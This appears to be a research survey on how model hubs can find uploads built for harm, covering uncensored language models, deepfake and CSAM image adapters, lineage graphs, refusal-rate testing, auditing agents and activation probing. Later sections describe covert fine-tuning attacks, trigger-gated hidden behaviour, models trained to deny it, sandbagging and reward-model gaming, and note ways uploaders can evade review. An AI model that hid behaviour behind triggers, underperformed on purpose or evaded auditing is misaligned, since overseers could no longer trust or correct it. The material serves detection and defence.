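People routinely compress language models so they can run large ones on ordinary computers. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose makers had removed safeguards, and 8,164 compressed versions, about 2.4 for each original. Searching for the originals' hashes would find none of the compressed versions. The compressed versions are also stored in other accounts, and often on other websites, so they stay available after a hub removes the original.

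### Counting from names and tags

The best-known count of deepfake models relies on what uploaders wrote. For *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell collected every Civitai model tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024, and found 34,439 models with 14.9 million downloads in total. They counted all of them as deepfake models because they had first looked through the tag and found that its models were almost always meant to produce photorealistic images of identifiable people. One account had uploaded 975 of the models. Not all the subjects were celebrities in the usual sense, and at least one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

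The widely quoted figure that 96% of deepfake models target women comes from a smaller set of about 2,080 models. The researchers started with 15,349 reasonably popular models from Civitai and Hugging Face whose names mentioned Stable Diffusion or Flux, two families of image models. They read each name and description and kept the models they judged the uploader had meant to depict a real person. In 96% of those, the subject appeared from the name to be a woman.

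Text reveals much less about whether a model is meant for sexual images. Of the "Celebrity" models, 14.5% had the tag "sexy", but only 77 had the tag "nude" and 46 the tag "nsfw". Civitai's rules at the time banned sexual pictures of real people on the site but did not clearly ban models that could make them, so uploaders had good reason to leave off explicit tags. For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images, so they could not check what the untagged models produce.

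A hand count found 197 deepfake models on Hugging Face in December 2024. Seven months later, 404 Media found over 5,000. The two searches covered different sets of models, so the difference doesn't measure growth. Repeating the hand count in July 2025 would still have missed most of the re-uploads 404 Media found, because a labeller can't tell what a model is for from a title like "LORA".

Wagner and Cetinic found almost the same total for Civitai using a different field in its records. Of 221,304 adapters, 33,804 (15.27%) carried a "person of interest" flag, which marks a model as imitating a real person. The agreement between the two counts is reassuring, but both miss any model that nobody marked.

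The title usually included the subject's name, which many uploaders had disguised by swapping letters for similar-looking digits or symbols. Wagner and Cetinic reversed the swaps, used software to pick out the names, and asked DeepSeek, a language model, to guess each person's profession and country. After they dropped fictional characters, groups and uncertain cases, and combined adapters of the same person, 16,078 people remained. Swapping letters does little to hide a name from anyone who looks for such swaps. The guesses about professions are less reliable, since the researchers kept only DeepSeek's first answer and warn that it may misclassify people.

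### Training records inside the file

Adapter files often begin with a header, a block of text that the training software writes automatically. It can list the training settings, the number of images and their captions. An uploader who has chosen a bland title may not have thought about the header, or may not know it exists.

Wagner and Cetinic looked for captions in the 40,000 most downloaded items on Civitai and found usable ones in about 11,000. Around half of those included at least one sexual term, and about 5.6% included terms for sexualised depictions of children. Captions describe the training images, so they are more direct evidence of what an adapter learned than its title is. But software wrote most of these captions, with more than 70% matching the style of captioning programs trained on an anime image board with a large vocabulary of explicit tags. People also run these programs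 on photographs, which they were not built for. A single explicit term may therefore be the program's mistake, but a mistake is much less likely when the same term appears on most of an adapter's training images.

Uploads often lack detailed training records. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) surveyed 63,288 image adapters from one large hub for the UK government's AI Security Institute. About 21% came from a training program that writes a detailed header. Another 45% came from a program that records little more than the base model, the number of training steps and a single trigger word, and the rest varied.

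A trigger word is a word in the prompt that calls up what the adapter learned. Trainers often pick a rare or made-up one, so that it doesn't clash with anything the base model already knows. Someone who wanted to hide an adapter's real subject could train it to respond only to such a word. They could also mix in ordinary images, a technique called regularisation, so that the adapter behaves innocently whenever the word is absent. Africa and colleagues checked the 13,224 adapters with detailed headers for signs of this:

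| Pattern in the header | Share of detailed headers |
|---|---|
| Rare trigger word | 12.4% |
| Rare trigger word, used on a minority of the images | 1.9% |
| Regularisation | 1.6% |
| Rare trigger word and regularisation together | 0.2% (22 adapters) |

These 22 adapters are not necessarily sinister. Someone training an adapter on their own dog might use an invented word for the dog and add pictures of other dogs so that the model can still generate other dogs. The low number is not very reassuring, because anyone trying to hide a subject can use software that records less, or remove the header, and so would not be among the 13,224. The survey shows that openly recorded concealment is rare, and that nearly four adapters in five have no detailed record for a hub to read. Africa and colleagues draw the same conclusion, which is why they built a detector that works from the weights.

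### Inferring safeguards from parents and datasets

The most useful clues about a language model are often on the pages for the model it was built from and the datasets it was trained on. Uploaders commonly name the earlier model and sometimes the datasets. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used these links to look for "uncensored" models, meaning models without safeguards against producing harmful content.

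One model's card had no information about safeguards, but its metadata showed that the uploader had fine-tuned an uncensored model on a dataset known to contain harmful material. This history suggested that the model would comply with harmful requests, and when the researchers later gave it 55 of them, it answered 51 without refusing.

To make such guesses automatically, Lin and colleagues built a graph. Each model or dataset is a node, and an arrow runs from each parent model or dataset to whatever somebody made from it. The arrows cover fine-tuning, merging, compression, plain copying and the use of a model to write a new dataset. For each node, an embedding model (software that represents text as numbers) turns the description, the recorded parents and some details from the configuration file into a list of 4,096 numbers, h. A neural network then computes a new list for node v from those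 of its neighbours u:

h′ᵥ = Σᵤ αᵥᵤ M hᵤ

Here M is a learned matrix, and the weights αᵥᵤ, which add up to 1, determine how much each neighbour counts. A final step converts h′ᵥ into a probability that the model is uncensored.

For simplicity, suppose a single number replaces the list. A model has an empty card, a parent that scores 0.2 for being uncensored, and a training dataset that scores 0.9. If the network gives the dataset a weight of 0.8 and the parent 0.2, the model's score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. The network has used the parent and dataset to classify a model that has no description, much as CreepRank used associations to classify phone apps.

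Lin and colleagues collected 17,104 language models, most of them by searching Hugging Face for terms such as "uncensored", and 1,309 associated datasets. They labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and 1,218 as censored, along with 171 datasets. Then they repeatedly trained the network on four fifths of the labelled examples and tested it on the remaining fifth. On models, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy |
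|---|---|
| Searching the metadata for keywords | 74.2% |
| Asking a Llama language model to read the metadata | 85.4% |
| Passing known labels along the links | 87.0% |
| The full method, with links and descriptions | 98.9% |

The last figure probably overstates how well the method works. The uncensored examples came from a directory of such models and from uploads tagged "uncensored". The censored ones came from companies and non-profits whose descriptions mentioned safety training. The test therefore contained few models that would be hard for a hub to classify, such as a hobbyist's harmless fine-tune with a careless description. A network could do well on the test partly by learning to tell official releases from amateur ones.

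The method flagged 11,598 of the 17,104 models. Lin and colleagues then gave 84 flagged models and 22 unflagged ones the same 55 requests, and concluded that all 84 were uncensored. On average, the flagged models answered 69% of the requests without a refusal, compared with 23% for the unflagged ones. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5, with averages of 4.24 for the flagged models and 1.94 for the unflagged ones. This is good evidence that most flags are correct, though the 84 were not a simple random sample. The researchers drew 12 models for each of four ways of making an uncensored model, then added the models those were derived from. The test also doesn't measure how many uncensored models the original search terms missed.

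Many false positives in the labelled set had disclaimers in their cards. Meta gave Llama-3.2-1B safety training but also warned that its output could be unpredictable, and the network classified the model as uncensored because of the warning. A conscientious uploader's model could be flagged for the same reason. False negatives tended to have more links to censored models and datasets than to uncensored ones. Entries with neither a description nor links produced both kinds of error.

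The study's label "uncensored" also doesn't mean that a model was made for abuse. The most downloaded model on the list, with nearly 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that the French company Mistral AI released without moderation mechanisms, so nobody had removed them. The method identifies models that will probably answer harmful requests, which is a capability rather than a purpose, and download counts don't measure how many people wanted a model for that use.

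### When nobody recorded the parent

Inference from lineage depends on somebody having recorded the lineage. Of the 1,620 flagged models made by training or fine-tuning, only 637 came with a list of datasets. Parent models are better documented, but the records are far from reliable. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out in *modelDNA* that Hugging Face's field for the parent model is optional and that nobody verifies it. They cite an earlier measurement in which more than 60% of the hub's models documented no parent.

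A model card may still name the parent when the structured field for it is missing, and so may other files. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) examined 2,055 cases in which a benchmark's creators had removed that field, and the remaining text on the card named the correct parent in 54.3% of them. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found parents in configuration files when the card omitted them, and the two sources agreed whenever both named one. Even so, *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) found that only 27.9% of surveyed people who publish models and 31.4% of those who reuse them had managed to trace the lineage of a model they wanted to use. The obstacle they named most often was that the model's creator had not documented its base model.

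A hub can also recover the parent from the weights, because fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads about half a million numbers from each type of weight matrix, always at the same positions, and compares them with numbers from known base models. If x and y are the two lists, their cosine similarity is

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

which is 1 when the lists are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated. A heavily compressed copy of one base model scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool can therefore recognise the compressed copies that a hash misses. It needs to download only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that might take up 15 gigabytes.

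The method extends to merged models. A merged model's weights are usually a weighted average of its parents' weights, so the numbers sampled from it are approximately the same weighted average of the parents' numbers, y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂. The tool solves for α₁ and α₂. For one merge with a published recipe, its estimates were within 0.011 of the true proportions.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 15 real models, comparing each with eight possible parents. It identified the correct parent for all 13 models whose parent was among the eight, and raised no false alarms in the 107 comparisons with wrong candidates. The test was small, however, and a tool that wrongly matched 1% of unrelated pairs would still have about a one-in-three chance of raising no false alarms in 107 comparisons. The tool also cannot detect distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's outputs, because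 the two models' weights need not be similar. Knowing the parent shows only where a model started, so it hardly helps if the parent is an ordinary base model and the uploader did not disclose the training data.

### What a label is worth as evidence

Labels on model hubs fall roughly into four kinds, and they support quite different conclusions.

An open label states the harmful use, as when a title pairs a celebrity's name with a sexual act or advertises a model for cyberattacks. Unless the upload is a tool for detecting that use, the label is strong evidence of purpose even if the model performs badly, because the uploader is offering it for that use. An open label doesn't guarantee that the hub will remove the model, though. Stokel-Walker found that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for offensive hacking while similar ones stayed up.

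A euphemistic label disguises the subject in a way that insiders can decode. Besides swapped letters, *Deepfakes on Demand* describes adapters named after a character instead of the actor, and 130 Flux adapters of women who appear in adult films. None of those 130 names contained an explicit sexual word, but many included a hint such as "(18+)". Once decoded, such a label identifies whom or what the model depicts nearly as well as an open one. The disguise also suggests that the uploader expected somebody to object, but this inference is weaker because a satirist may also disguise a politician's name to get past a filter.

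"Uncensored" is the most common ambiguous label. It normally means that the model refuses less, which people want for many reasons. Lin and colleagues searched the metadata of their flagged models for functions that uploaders mentioned. The most common was uncensored content in general, found in 44% of the models. Others included erotic role-play, violent content, hacking, and medical and anatomical questions, and about a quarter of the models had more than one function. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". The developer has an interest in saying so, but the description fits what the edit does.

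The size of this group depends heavily on who is counting and how:

| Count | What it includes | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Over 6,500 (Stokel-Walker) | Models tagged with terms such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" | July 2026 |
| 11,598 (Lin and colleagues) | Models that the graph method classed as uncensored | To July 2025 |
| 12,360 (10a Labs) | Models, compressed copies, merges and datasets linked to removing safeguards | January 2024 to March 2026 |
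| 3,471 (10a Labs) | Original models only | January 2024 to March 2026 |

10a Labs began with 17,727 search results, most of them from keyword searches, and discarded 30.3% as false positives that had nothing to do with removing safeguards. That share is uncertain because GPT-5 sorted the results in a single pass and nobody checked its decisions against human judgements.

The applications other people build with a model can help narrow down its possible purposes. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models, and classed 25% as explicitly malicious. The other 75% could have served legitimate or harmful ends. But the applications' developers chose these uses, and the model's uploader may not know about them.

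"For research" is even more ambiguous, because anyone can write it. The phrase is more credible when backed by something harder to fake, such as a paper that describes the model, a university account, or an access gate where someone reviews requests. Without such backing, a reviewer should treat it as no evidence either way.

A blank label is weaker evidence of guilt than it may seem. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million Hugging Face models, found that 67% had a model card, so about a third had none. Suppose that 1% of uploads are harmful and that 60% of the harmful ones lack a card, compared with 33% of the rest. The share of card-less uploads that are harmful is then

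(0.01 × 0.60) / (0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.33) ≈ 1.8%

The 1% and the 60% are invented, but because a third of all model cards are missing, a blank card would not be strong evidence of a concealed purpose on its own under any plausible figures.

A reviewer can check a blank upload by looking at the files stored with it and the account that posted it. In July 2025 Transformer found a video model of an actress whose file name did not mention pornography, but the uploader had stored it in a directory full of models clearly meant for making pornography. A handful of accounts had uploaded much of the Civitai material, and one of them mentioned the archiving project in its profile. A reviewer who has found one bad file can follow such connections to many others in an afternoon.

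Sharing an account is much weaker evidence when the account is large and automated. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted, but one of them had converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, and uncensored models were a small, incidental part of its output. A hub that treated everything from that account as suspect would spend most of its time reviewing ordinary conversions.

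## Testing an upload by running it

A reviewer can still run an upload that has a blank card, no training header and no match in any list of hashes. But a fine-tuned model inherits most of its abilities from its base model, so an alarming output may not result from the fine-tuning. To find out, the reviewer has to run both models and compare their outputs.

### Comparing an upload with its base model

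The tester gives the same prompts to the upload and its base model under the same settings, and scores both sets of outputs by the same rule. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, fine-tuning probably caused the difference, so the difference is evidence of specialisation.

To get the base model's picture when testing an image adapter, the tester sets the adapter's strength to zero. Image generators start from random noise, so both pictures in a pair should start from the same noise. Suppose the prompt asks for a woman reading in a café. If the base model draws twenty different women and the adapter draws the same woman twenty times, the adapter has learned a particular face. Face-recognition software can confirm that the faces match even if nobody at the hub knows who she is.

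With a language model, the usual measure is how often it refuses harmful requests. Imagine that a hub gives 200 such requests to an upload described as a cooking assistant, and to its base model, with these invented results:

| | Upload refuses | Upload answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model refuses | 126 | 54 | 180 |
| Base model answers | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

The refusal rate has fallen from 90% to 65%, a difference of 25 percentage points. Some of that could be luck in the choice of prompts. Because both models received the same prompts, the estimate of the difference depends only on those where they disagreed. Let b be the number that only the base model refused (54), c the number that only the upload refused (4), and n the number of prompts. The difference d and its standard error SE are

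d = (b − c) / n = 0.25

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(58 − 12.5) / 200 ≈ 0.034

An approximate 95% confidence interval, d ± 1.96 × SE, runs from about 18 to 32 points, so the fall is very unlikely to be due to chance. With a tenth as many prompts, the interval would be about three times as wide.

The interval accounts only for luck in drawing these 200 prompts from a larger pool of similar ones, not for requests that the pool lacks. If somebody fine-tuned the cooking assistant to write fraudulent emails in Portuguese and every prompt is in English, the test may miss this behavior.

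The result also depends on which base model the hub compares the upload with. Suppose someone trains an abliterated model on recipes. The upload will refuse far less than the original base model, but no less than its immediate parent, because this uploader added only recipes. Comparing an upload with its immediate parent measures what the uploader changed. To judge what a visitor could do with the file, the hub needs only the upload's own score.

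Scoring also takes care. Software that searches for phrases like "I can't help" will miscount models that open with a refusal and then answer in full. Other models answer with nonsense that would help nobody. The reason given for a request matters too, since many models will answer questions from a self-described researcher that they refuse from someone who states a harmful aim. The tester should give both models the same reason, and preferably repeat the test with several different reasons.

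Abliterated models are easy to recognise this way because they typically answer nearly everything that their base models refused. Even models that Lin and colleagues did not flag as uncensored answered some of the harmful requests, so a few harmful answers are normal. Without the base model's score, a tester cannot tell whether fine-tuning had any effect.

### An audit of Hugging Face's demos

The most detailed public test of what people can do on a model hub is *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), published by AI Forensics, a non-profit that audits online platforms. Bouchaud and Semenzin examined whether Spaces, the browser demos on Hugging Face, help people make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). They looked separately at the demos' safeguards, the capability of the models behind them, and what visitors asked for.

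To check the safeguards, they collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 kinds of generative task on 25 June 2026. They then used a language model, GLM-5.2, to look for moderation in the source code of every Space that produced images or video. Only 3% of these Spaces checked their outputs, and none checked the prompts or pictures that users submitted. Most of that 3% used a check supplied with Stable Diffusion, which withholds an image if it looks sexually explicit.

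The review covered only the code of each Space. A demo without a filter might still be safe if the model behind it refuses harmful requests, and Bouchaud and Semenzin warn that the automated reading of the code may contain mistakes. A missing filter also isn't a sign of bad intent, since the 97% would include a student who built a demo for restoring old photographs in an afternoon and never thought about misuse.

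In a much smaller test of capability, Bouchaud and Semenzin gave an AI-generated picture of a person to each of the nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces, with one plain request to undress that person. Seven complied. The testers did not try to get around refusals, so a more persistent user might have gotten the other two to comply.

Nine models are too few to estimate a rate for the whole hub. But if most popular editing models can undress a person in a photograph, that ability is weak evidence that a particular upload was built for that purpose. The audit did not compare the nine models with their base models, so it cannot show whether anyone trained them to do this or they learned it from general training data.

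To study how people use image-editing Spaces, Bouchaud and Semenzin put up their own and recorded what visitors typed for a week. Every visitor received an error message instead of a picture. The researchers logged no accounts, device identifiers or IP addresses. After removing duplicates, they had 1,081 requests in 33 languages, which they sorted with Google's Gemma 4 model and checked in part by hand.

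They classed 73% of the requests, about 790, as sexual. Of those, 83% asked to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the submitted picture, and 95% of the people targeted in this way were women. Of all the sexual requests, 6.7%, roughly 53, targeted a minor, and a working tool that complied would have produced CSAM.

Recognisable people accounted for only 3.6% of requests. Someone has to train a separate adapter for each celebrity on Civitai, but an editing model needs only a photograph, so it works equally well on a classmate or a colleague. A hub that looked only for adapters of named people would miss the tools that threaten most potential victims. However, some of the submitted pictures may have been AI-generated, and the audit could not establish how many showed real people.

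Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual. That is reasonable when comparing them with demos that openly offer to undress people, but the figure could be too high for ordinary editing demos, because someone who gets an error message may reword the request and try again, and removing duplicates does not catch rewordings. The researchers recorded no identities, to protect visitors' privacy, so nobody can tell how many people made the 790 sexual requests.

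The experiment also illustrates why the way people use a demo does not reveal its uploader's purpose. The researchers who uploaded these demos advertised nothing sexual, told visitors not to submit personal information or pictures they had no rights to, and made sure that the demos output no images. Nearly three quarters of the requests were still sexual. A hub that judged the demos by these requests would have wrongly concluded that AI Forensics was running an undressing service.

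### Letting an AI agent investigate

An AI agent can follow up on an odd answer, which a fixed list of prompts cannot do. Egler, Schulman and Carlini built such an agent in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) for companies that let customers fine-tune a language model through a paid service. These companies have the customer's training data and the model from before and after fine-tuning. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, could read the data, ask both models the same question, write code, and run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests. It could also adapt the benchmark to what it found in the data. Each audit ended with a risk score from 0 to 10.

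Egler and colleagues tried the agent on 13 fine-tuned GPT models. Eight came from published attacks that remove a model's safeguards while hiding the fact from the company, and five came from benign training. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools. The table gives its recall, here the share of audits of adversarial models that scored above the threshold:

| What the agent could use | Recall at a 1% false positive rate | AUROC |
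|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 0.563 |
| The standard benchmark | 19.4% | 0.761 |
| The training data | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| Training data, questions and an adapted benchmark | 47.7% | 0.865 |
| All tools | 56.2% | 0.811 |

A hub can usually use only the tools in the top two rows, because uploaders rarely supply their training data. Even when they list a dataset, a hub cannot easily check that it is the one they used. Without the data, questioning the models was barely better than guessing. Most of these attacks produce harmful answers only when the user words a request in a particular way, and the agent learned that wording from the data. A hub without the data would probably try questions and the benchmark together, but Egler and colleagues did not test that combination.

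The results are hard to transfer to public hubs for two reasons. First, the attacks were unusually well hidden, because their designers wanted to deceive the company doing the training. People who upload to a hub can train on their own computers and mostly don't need such methods, so recall on an ordinary abliterated model should be much higher. Second, the false positive rate comes from only 100 audits of five benign models, so one per cent is a single audit. Auditing the same five models repeatedly shows how consistent the agent is, but a hub would need to know how it treats thousands of different harmless uploads.

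Repeating the audits did help. In another experiment, a second agent read ten earlier audits of a model, investigated further and gave its own score. Using only the training data and questions, it achieved 49.4% recall with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools.

### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Several of the agent's false alarms had a real basis. One of the benign models was trained on text in Kashmiri, a language with little training material, and it sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not especially helpful or coherent. Another was trained on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. Egler and colleagues cite research by Qi and colleagues showing that even this kind of training can interfere with a model's safeguards. This is likely because the examples almost always show a model answering,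 so the training rewards answering in general.

The invented cooking assistant's refusal rate fell by 25 points, and the confidence interval almost rules out chance, but training on thousands of recipes might have caused the fall without anyone intending it. A hub would need to know how much refusals usually fall after harmless training. It could fine-tune the same base model on a dozen ordinary datasets and measure the change each time. A fall of 25 points would be unremarkable if the results ranged from 5 to 30, but it would justify a closer look at the cooking assistant if none exceeded 8.

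Even an unusually large fall in refusals would not prove that the uploader intended it. The evidence would be stronger if the upload also answered one kind of harmful request more skilfully than its base model, since training on harmless data such as recipes should not make a model better at writing malware. A hub more worried about misuse by visitors than about the uploader may care less about the cause, because a model weakened by accident gives the same answers as one weakened deliberately.

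Some of the agent's other high scores depended on a debatable view of what counts as harm. It rated a model trained on protein and disease data as risky because it classed the answers as false medical information. It also flagged a model trained on insecure code meant for teaching, and someone might indeed use that model to find security flaws. A more persistent agent makes this problem worse because, as Egler and colleagues point out, a strong enough auditor can talk a benign model into misbehaving and then report it as dangerous.

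### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

A fine-tuned model can behave exactly like its base model until a particular word or phrase appears in the prompt. Testers cannot find such a trigger by trying every possible input. A computer could test all 1,000 three-digit codes in an evening, but there are about 209 billion eight-letter strings. An image adapter that responds only to an invented word presents the same difficulty.

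Uploaders who want other people to use a model have to tell them the trigger. They may put it in the model card or the file's header, where a reviewer can read it. If they publish it on another website, as the group that copied Civitai's models did with its index, the hub has to find that site. A careful uploader can therefore defeat a test that relies only on prompts, though fewer people will then use the model.

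### Training a model to describe its own fine-tuning

Researchers have recently found a way to partly get around triggers by making the fine-tuned model describe what it learned. Simply asking the model doesn't work well, but *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces a trained adapter that makes the answers much more accurate.

They first fine-tuned thousands of copies of one base model, each to bring up a different topic, such as basketball, whenever the prompt began with a secret code. Because they had chosen the topics, they knew the right description of every model. They then trained a single LoRA adapter that, when loaded on top of any of these models, made it name its topic when asked "What topic were you trained on?"

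Let M be the base model's weights, Δᵢ the change that fine-tuning made to produce model i, A the describing adapter, q the question and yᵢ the correct answer. The training adjusts A to minimise

L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | q; M + Δᵢ + A)

P is the probability that the combined model gives the correct answer. The weights M and Δᵢ stay fixed. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 models and tested it on 100 others, because an adapter that had only memorised the topics would fail on a new model.

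Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for closeness to the true topic. On Qwen3-4B, a small model, the describing adapter averaged 4.76, compared with 1.21 for asking the same question without it and 1.38 for guessing the topic from the replies to twenty ordinary questions. The adapter needed no trigger, and it still scored above 4.5 when the models used kinds of trigger that had not appeared in its training.

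It was also very narrow. Goel and colleagues trained another describing adapter to summarise news stories that a model had learned, and it scored 4.22 on that task. When they used each adapter on the other's task, the scores dropped to 1.25 and 1.22, about as low as simply asking the model. They also tried to recover the triggers themselves, but got no correct answers in 100 for any of the five models. A hub might therefore learn that a model has a hidden topic but not what triggers it, which would make the description hard to check.

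The method applies much more broadly when its training is more varied. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a far larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, to have hundreds of different habits, from giving bad safety advice to always choosing the cheapest house. They then added a stage of training that favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones.

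An investigating agent equipped with the adapter made ten guesses about each model in AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours and further training to deny them. At least one guess was right in 59% of investigations, compared with 53% for the next best tool. A separate test used nine models trained to answer harmful requests written in code. The adapter's training had included no models like these. A program condensed the adapter's answers into five guesses, which identified the missing refusals at least once for seven of the nine models and in 57.8% of attempts overall, but the adapter never mentioned the code.

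These scores are less useful to a hub than they look because they don't measure how often the adapter would wrongly flag a harmless upload. Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, and one correct guess in ten counts as a success. An experiment by Shenoy and colleagues, which looked for models that deliberately underperform on tests, gives a rough idea of the false alarm rate. The adapter described such behaviour in 33.0% of its answers about two models that did this, and in 15.8% of those about models that did not. A hub should treat each description as a lead and run the model to confirm it.

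The method can also miss the purpose behind a set of behaviours, which is closer to what a hub needs to detect. One model had learned 52 habits, all aimed at getting high scores from an automated scoring system. The adapter revealed 16 of the habits, compared with 2 without it, but it never revealed the aim.

A hub would need a separate describing adapter for each popular base model and reliable records of which model each upload was derived from. The adapter is also weaker on behaviour that was already present in the model it was trained on. The rate of correct descriptions fell from 22% to 8% in one test and from 26% to 10% in another. The adapter may therefore miss harmful training that happened in a parent model the hub uses as its starting point. Both studies tested only language models, not the image adapters that cause most of the NCII problem.

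### What it costs to run everything

Lin and colleagues dismissed testing every language model on Hugging Face. They estimated that there were 700,000 in June 2024 and that each would take at least ten minutes to install. At ten minutes each, installing them all would take about 13 years on one machine. That is impractical for a university team, but 100 machines could do it in about seven weeks, and a hub already has the files on its own servers.

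Testing only new uploads would take less work. Hugging Face gains about 2,400 models a day, and if each took ten minutes to set up, setup alone would keep 17 machines running around the clock. The largest language models need far more machine time, while LoRA adapters need less because a tester can load the base model once and swap the small adapter files in and out.

Using an agent to audit uploads adds to the cost. Egler and colleagues paid about $1 for an audit that took several minutes and used training data and questions. Auditing 2,400 uploads a day at that price would cost just under $900,000 a year, not counting the machines that run the uploads. That sum alone would not rule out platform-wide scanning for Hugging Face, a company worth billions, though it reportedly considers such scanning infeasible. A bigger drawback is that the $1 audits had a recall of only 20.3% at a 1% false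 positive rate, even with training data that a hub would usually lack. More accurate audits cost more, so a hub would do well to save them for uploads that other evidence already makes suspicious.

### When the test itself may be a crime

The obvious test for the most serious category of upload is to prompt the model for an image that the law forbids. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) confirms that creating, possessing or distributing child sexual abuse images is already illegal, including when AI generates them. A tester who prompts a suspect model for such an image and gets one has created it.

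A tester can avoid harming real adults by using a synthetic person, as Bouchaud and Semenzin did. This does not work for CSAM, because UK law also covers realistic images of children who don't exist. Testing for something lawful, such as whether an adapter makes adult nudity more likely, gives only indirect evidence, because many harmless adult-content adapters would give the same result.

Even well-intentioned testers have faced legal uncertainty. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025), then writing as a Home Office minister, said that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they tested whether an AI model could produce CSAM, extreme pornography or NCII. Developers therefore could not check whether their safeguards worked.

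The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is meant to fix this by letting the Secretary of State make regulations that create defences for people the government has authorised to test technology. The permitted work includes investigating whether someone made or adapted a tool to create prohibited material, and testing whether anyone could use it that way, which is close to the distinction between purpose and capability. The offences covered include making indecent images of children, creating a purported intimate image of an adult, and asking someone else to create one. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees for it and withdraw it.

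This power came into force on 29 June 2026, but a hub or research group has the defence only once ministers have made the regulations and authorised it to test. A British authorisation would not protect against prosecution in other countries.

The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool adapted to generate CSAM, but that offence was still not in force in late August 2026. Someone who holds such a tool to prevent or detect crime will have a defence, but it does not extend to the older offences of making an image. A hub that may lawfully keep a suspect adapter for investigation could therefore still break the law by running it. That gives hubs a strong reason to look for detection methods that produce no output.

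## Measuring internal responses without producing output

A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, computes many intermediate values before it produces a picture, and a tester can record those values without producing the picture. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Evaluation without Generation* to look for adapters trained on CSAM. The researchers, from MIT, Boston University and the child-safety non-profit Thorn, needed a method that produces no images because US law, like UK law, forbids generating CSAM even for a test.

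The researchers asked whether a tester could predict if somebody had trained an adapter Δ directly on material from a given harmful category. The label y(Δ) is 1 if so and 0 otherwise. The tester has the adapter and its base model, but no training data and no outputs. This question is narrower than whether a model could produce CSAM, because it concerns only the adapter's specialisation.

Suriyakumar and colleagues set three requirements for a detection method. It must work from the adapter and base model alone, without prompts, outputs or human reviewers. It must scale, which means it is practical to run on every upload and reduces each adapter to a list of numbers short enough to store. It must also be robust, responding to what the adapter learned and ignoring incidental features of how it was trained.

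Robustness is the hardest of these to check. If people who make pornographic adapters tend to train them for longer, a classifier could score well by detecting long training, and an uploader could defeat it by shortening the training. A classifier might also learn to recognise one collection of photographs and fail on adapters trained on other photographs of the same subject. Suriyakumar and colleagues wanted a method that relies on what adapters trained on the same kind of material have in common.

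### Gaussian probing step by step

A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in steps, often about 30. Most models work on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, and a separate decoder turns the finished latent into a visible picture. At each step the latent passes through the network's layers, and the numbers a layer passes on are its activations.

Gaussian probing works as follows:

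1. Draw a grid of random numbers from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. This grid is a probe.
2. Load the adapter into its base model and run the denoising steps on the probe, without a prompt.
3. At every step, record the activations at a chosen layer, such as one in the middle of the network.
4. Average the activations over the steps, repeat with many more probes, and average over the probes.
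5. Train a linear classifier on the averages from adapters whose category is already known.

For m probes and T steps, the averaged feature is

Φ(Δ) = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/T) Σₜ Hₜ(Δ; νⱼ)

where νⱼ is the j-th probe and Hₜ(Δ; νⱼ) is the list of activations it causes at step t. Suppose there are two probes, three steps and a single activation. If the first probe gives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the second gives 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their averages are 0.4 and 0.6, and the feature is 0.5. Real features are much longer, but every adapter for a given base model gets a list of the same length, whatever its rank. The classifier multiplies each number in the list by a learned weight, adds up the results for each category, and picks the category with the highest total.

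It isn't obvious why a model's response to noise should reveal its training. Suriyakumar and colleagues justify the idea with a linear approximation. For a small adapter,

Hₜ(Δ; ν) − Hₜ(0; ν) ≈ Jₜ(ν) vec(Δ)

The left side is the change in activations that the adapter causes. On the right, vec(Δ) is the adapter's weight changes written as one long list, and Jₜ(ν) is the matrix of each activation's sensitivity to each weight in the base model. Weight changes that barely affect the computation almost vanish when multiplied by this matrix, so probing mainly picks up the changes that affect it more. Because an adapter's update has low rank, it can shift the activations in only relatively few directions, which gives a simple classifier a better chance of separating harmful adapters from harmless ones.

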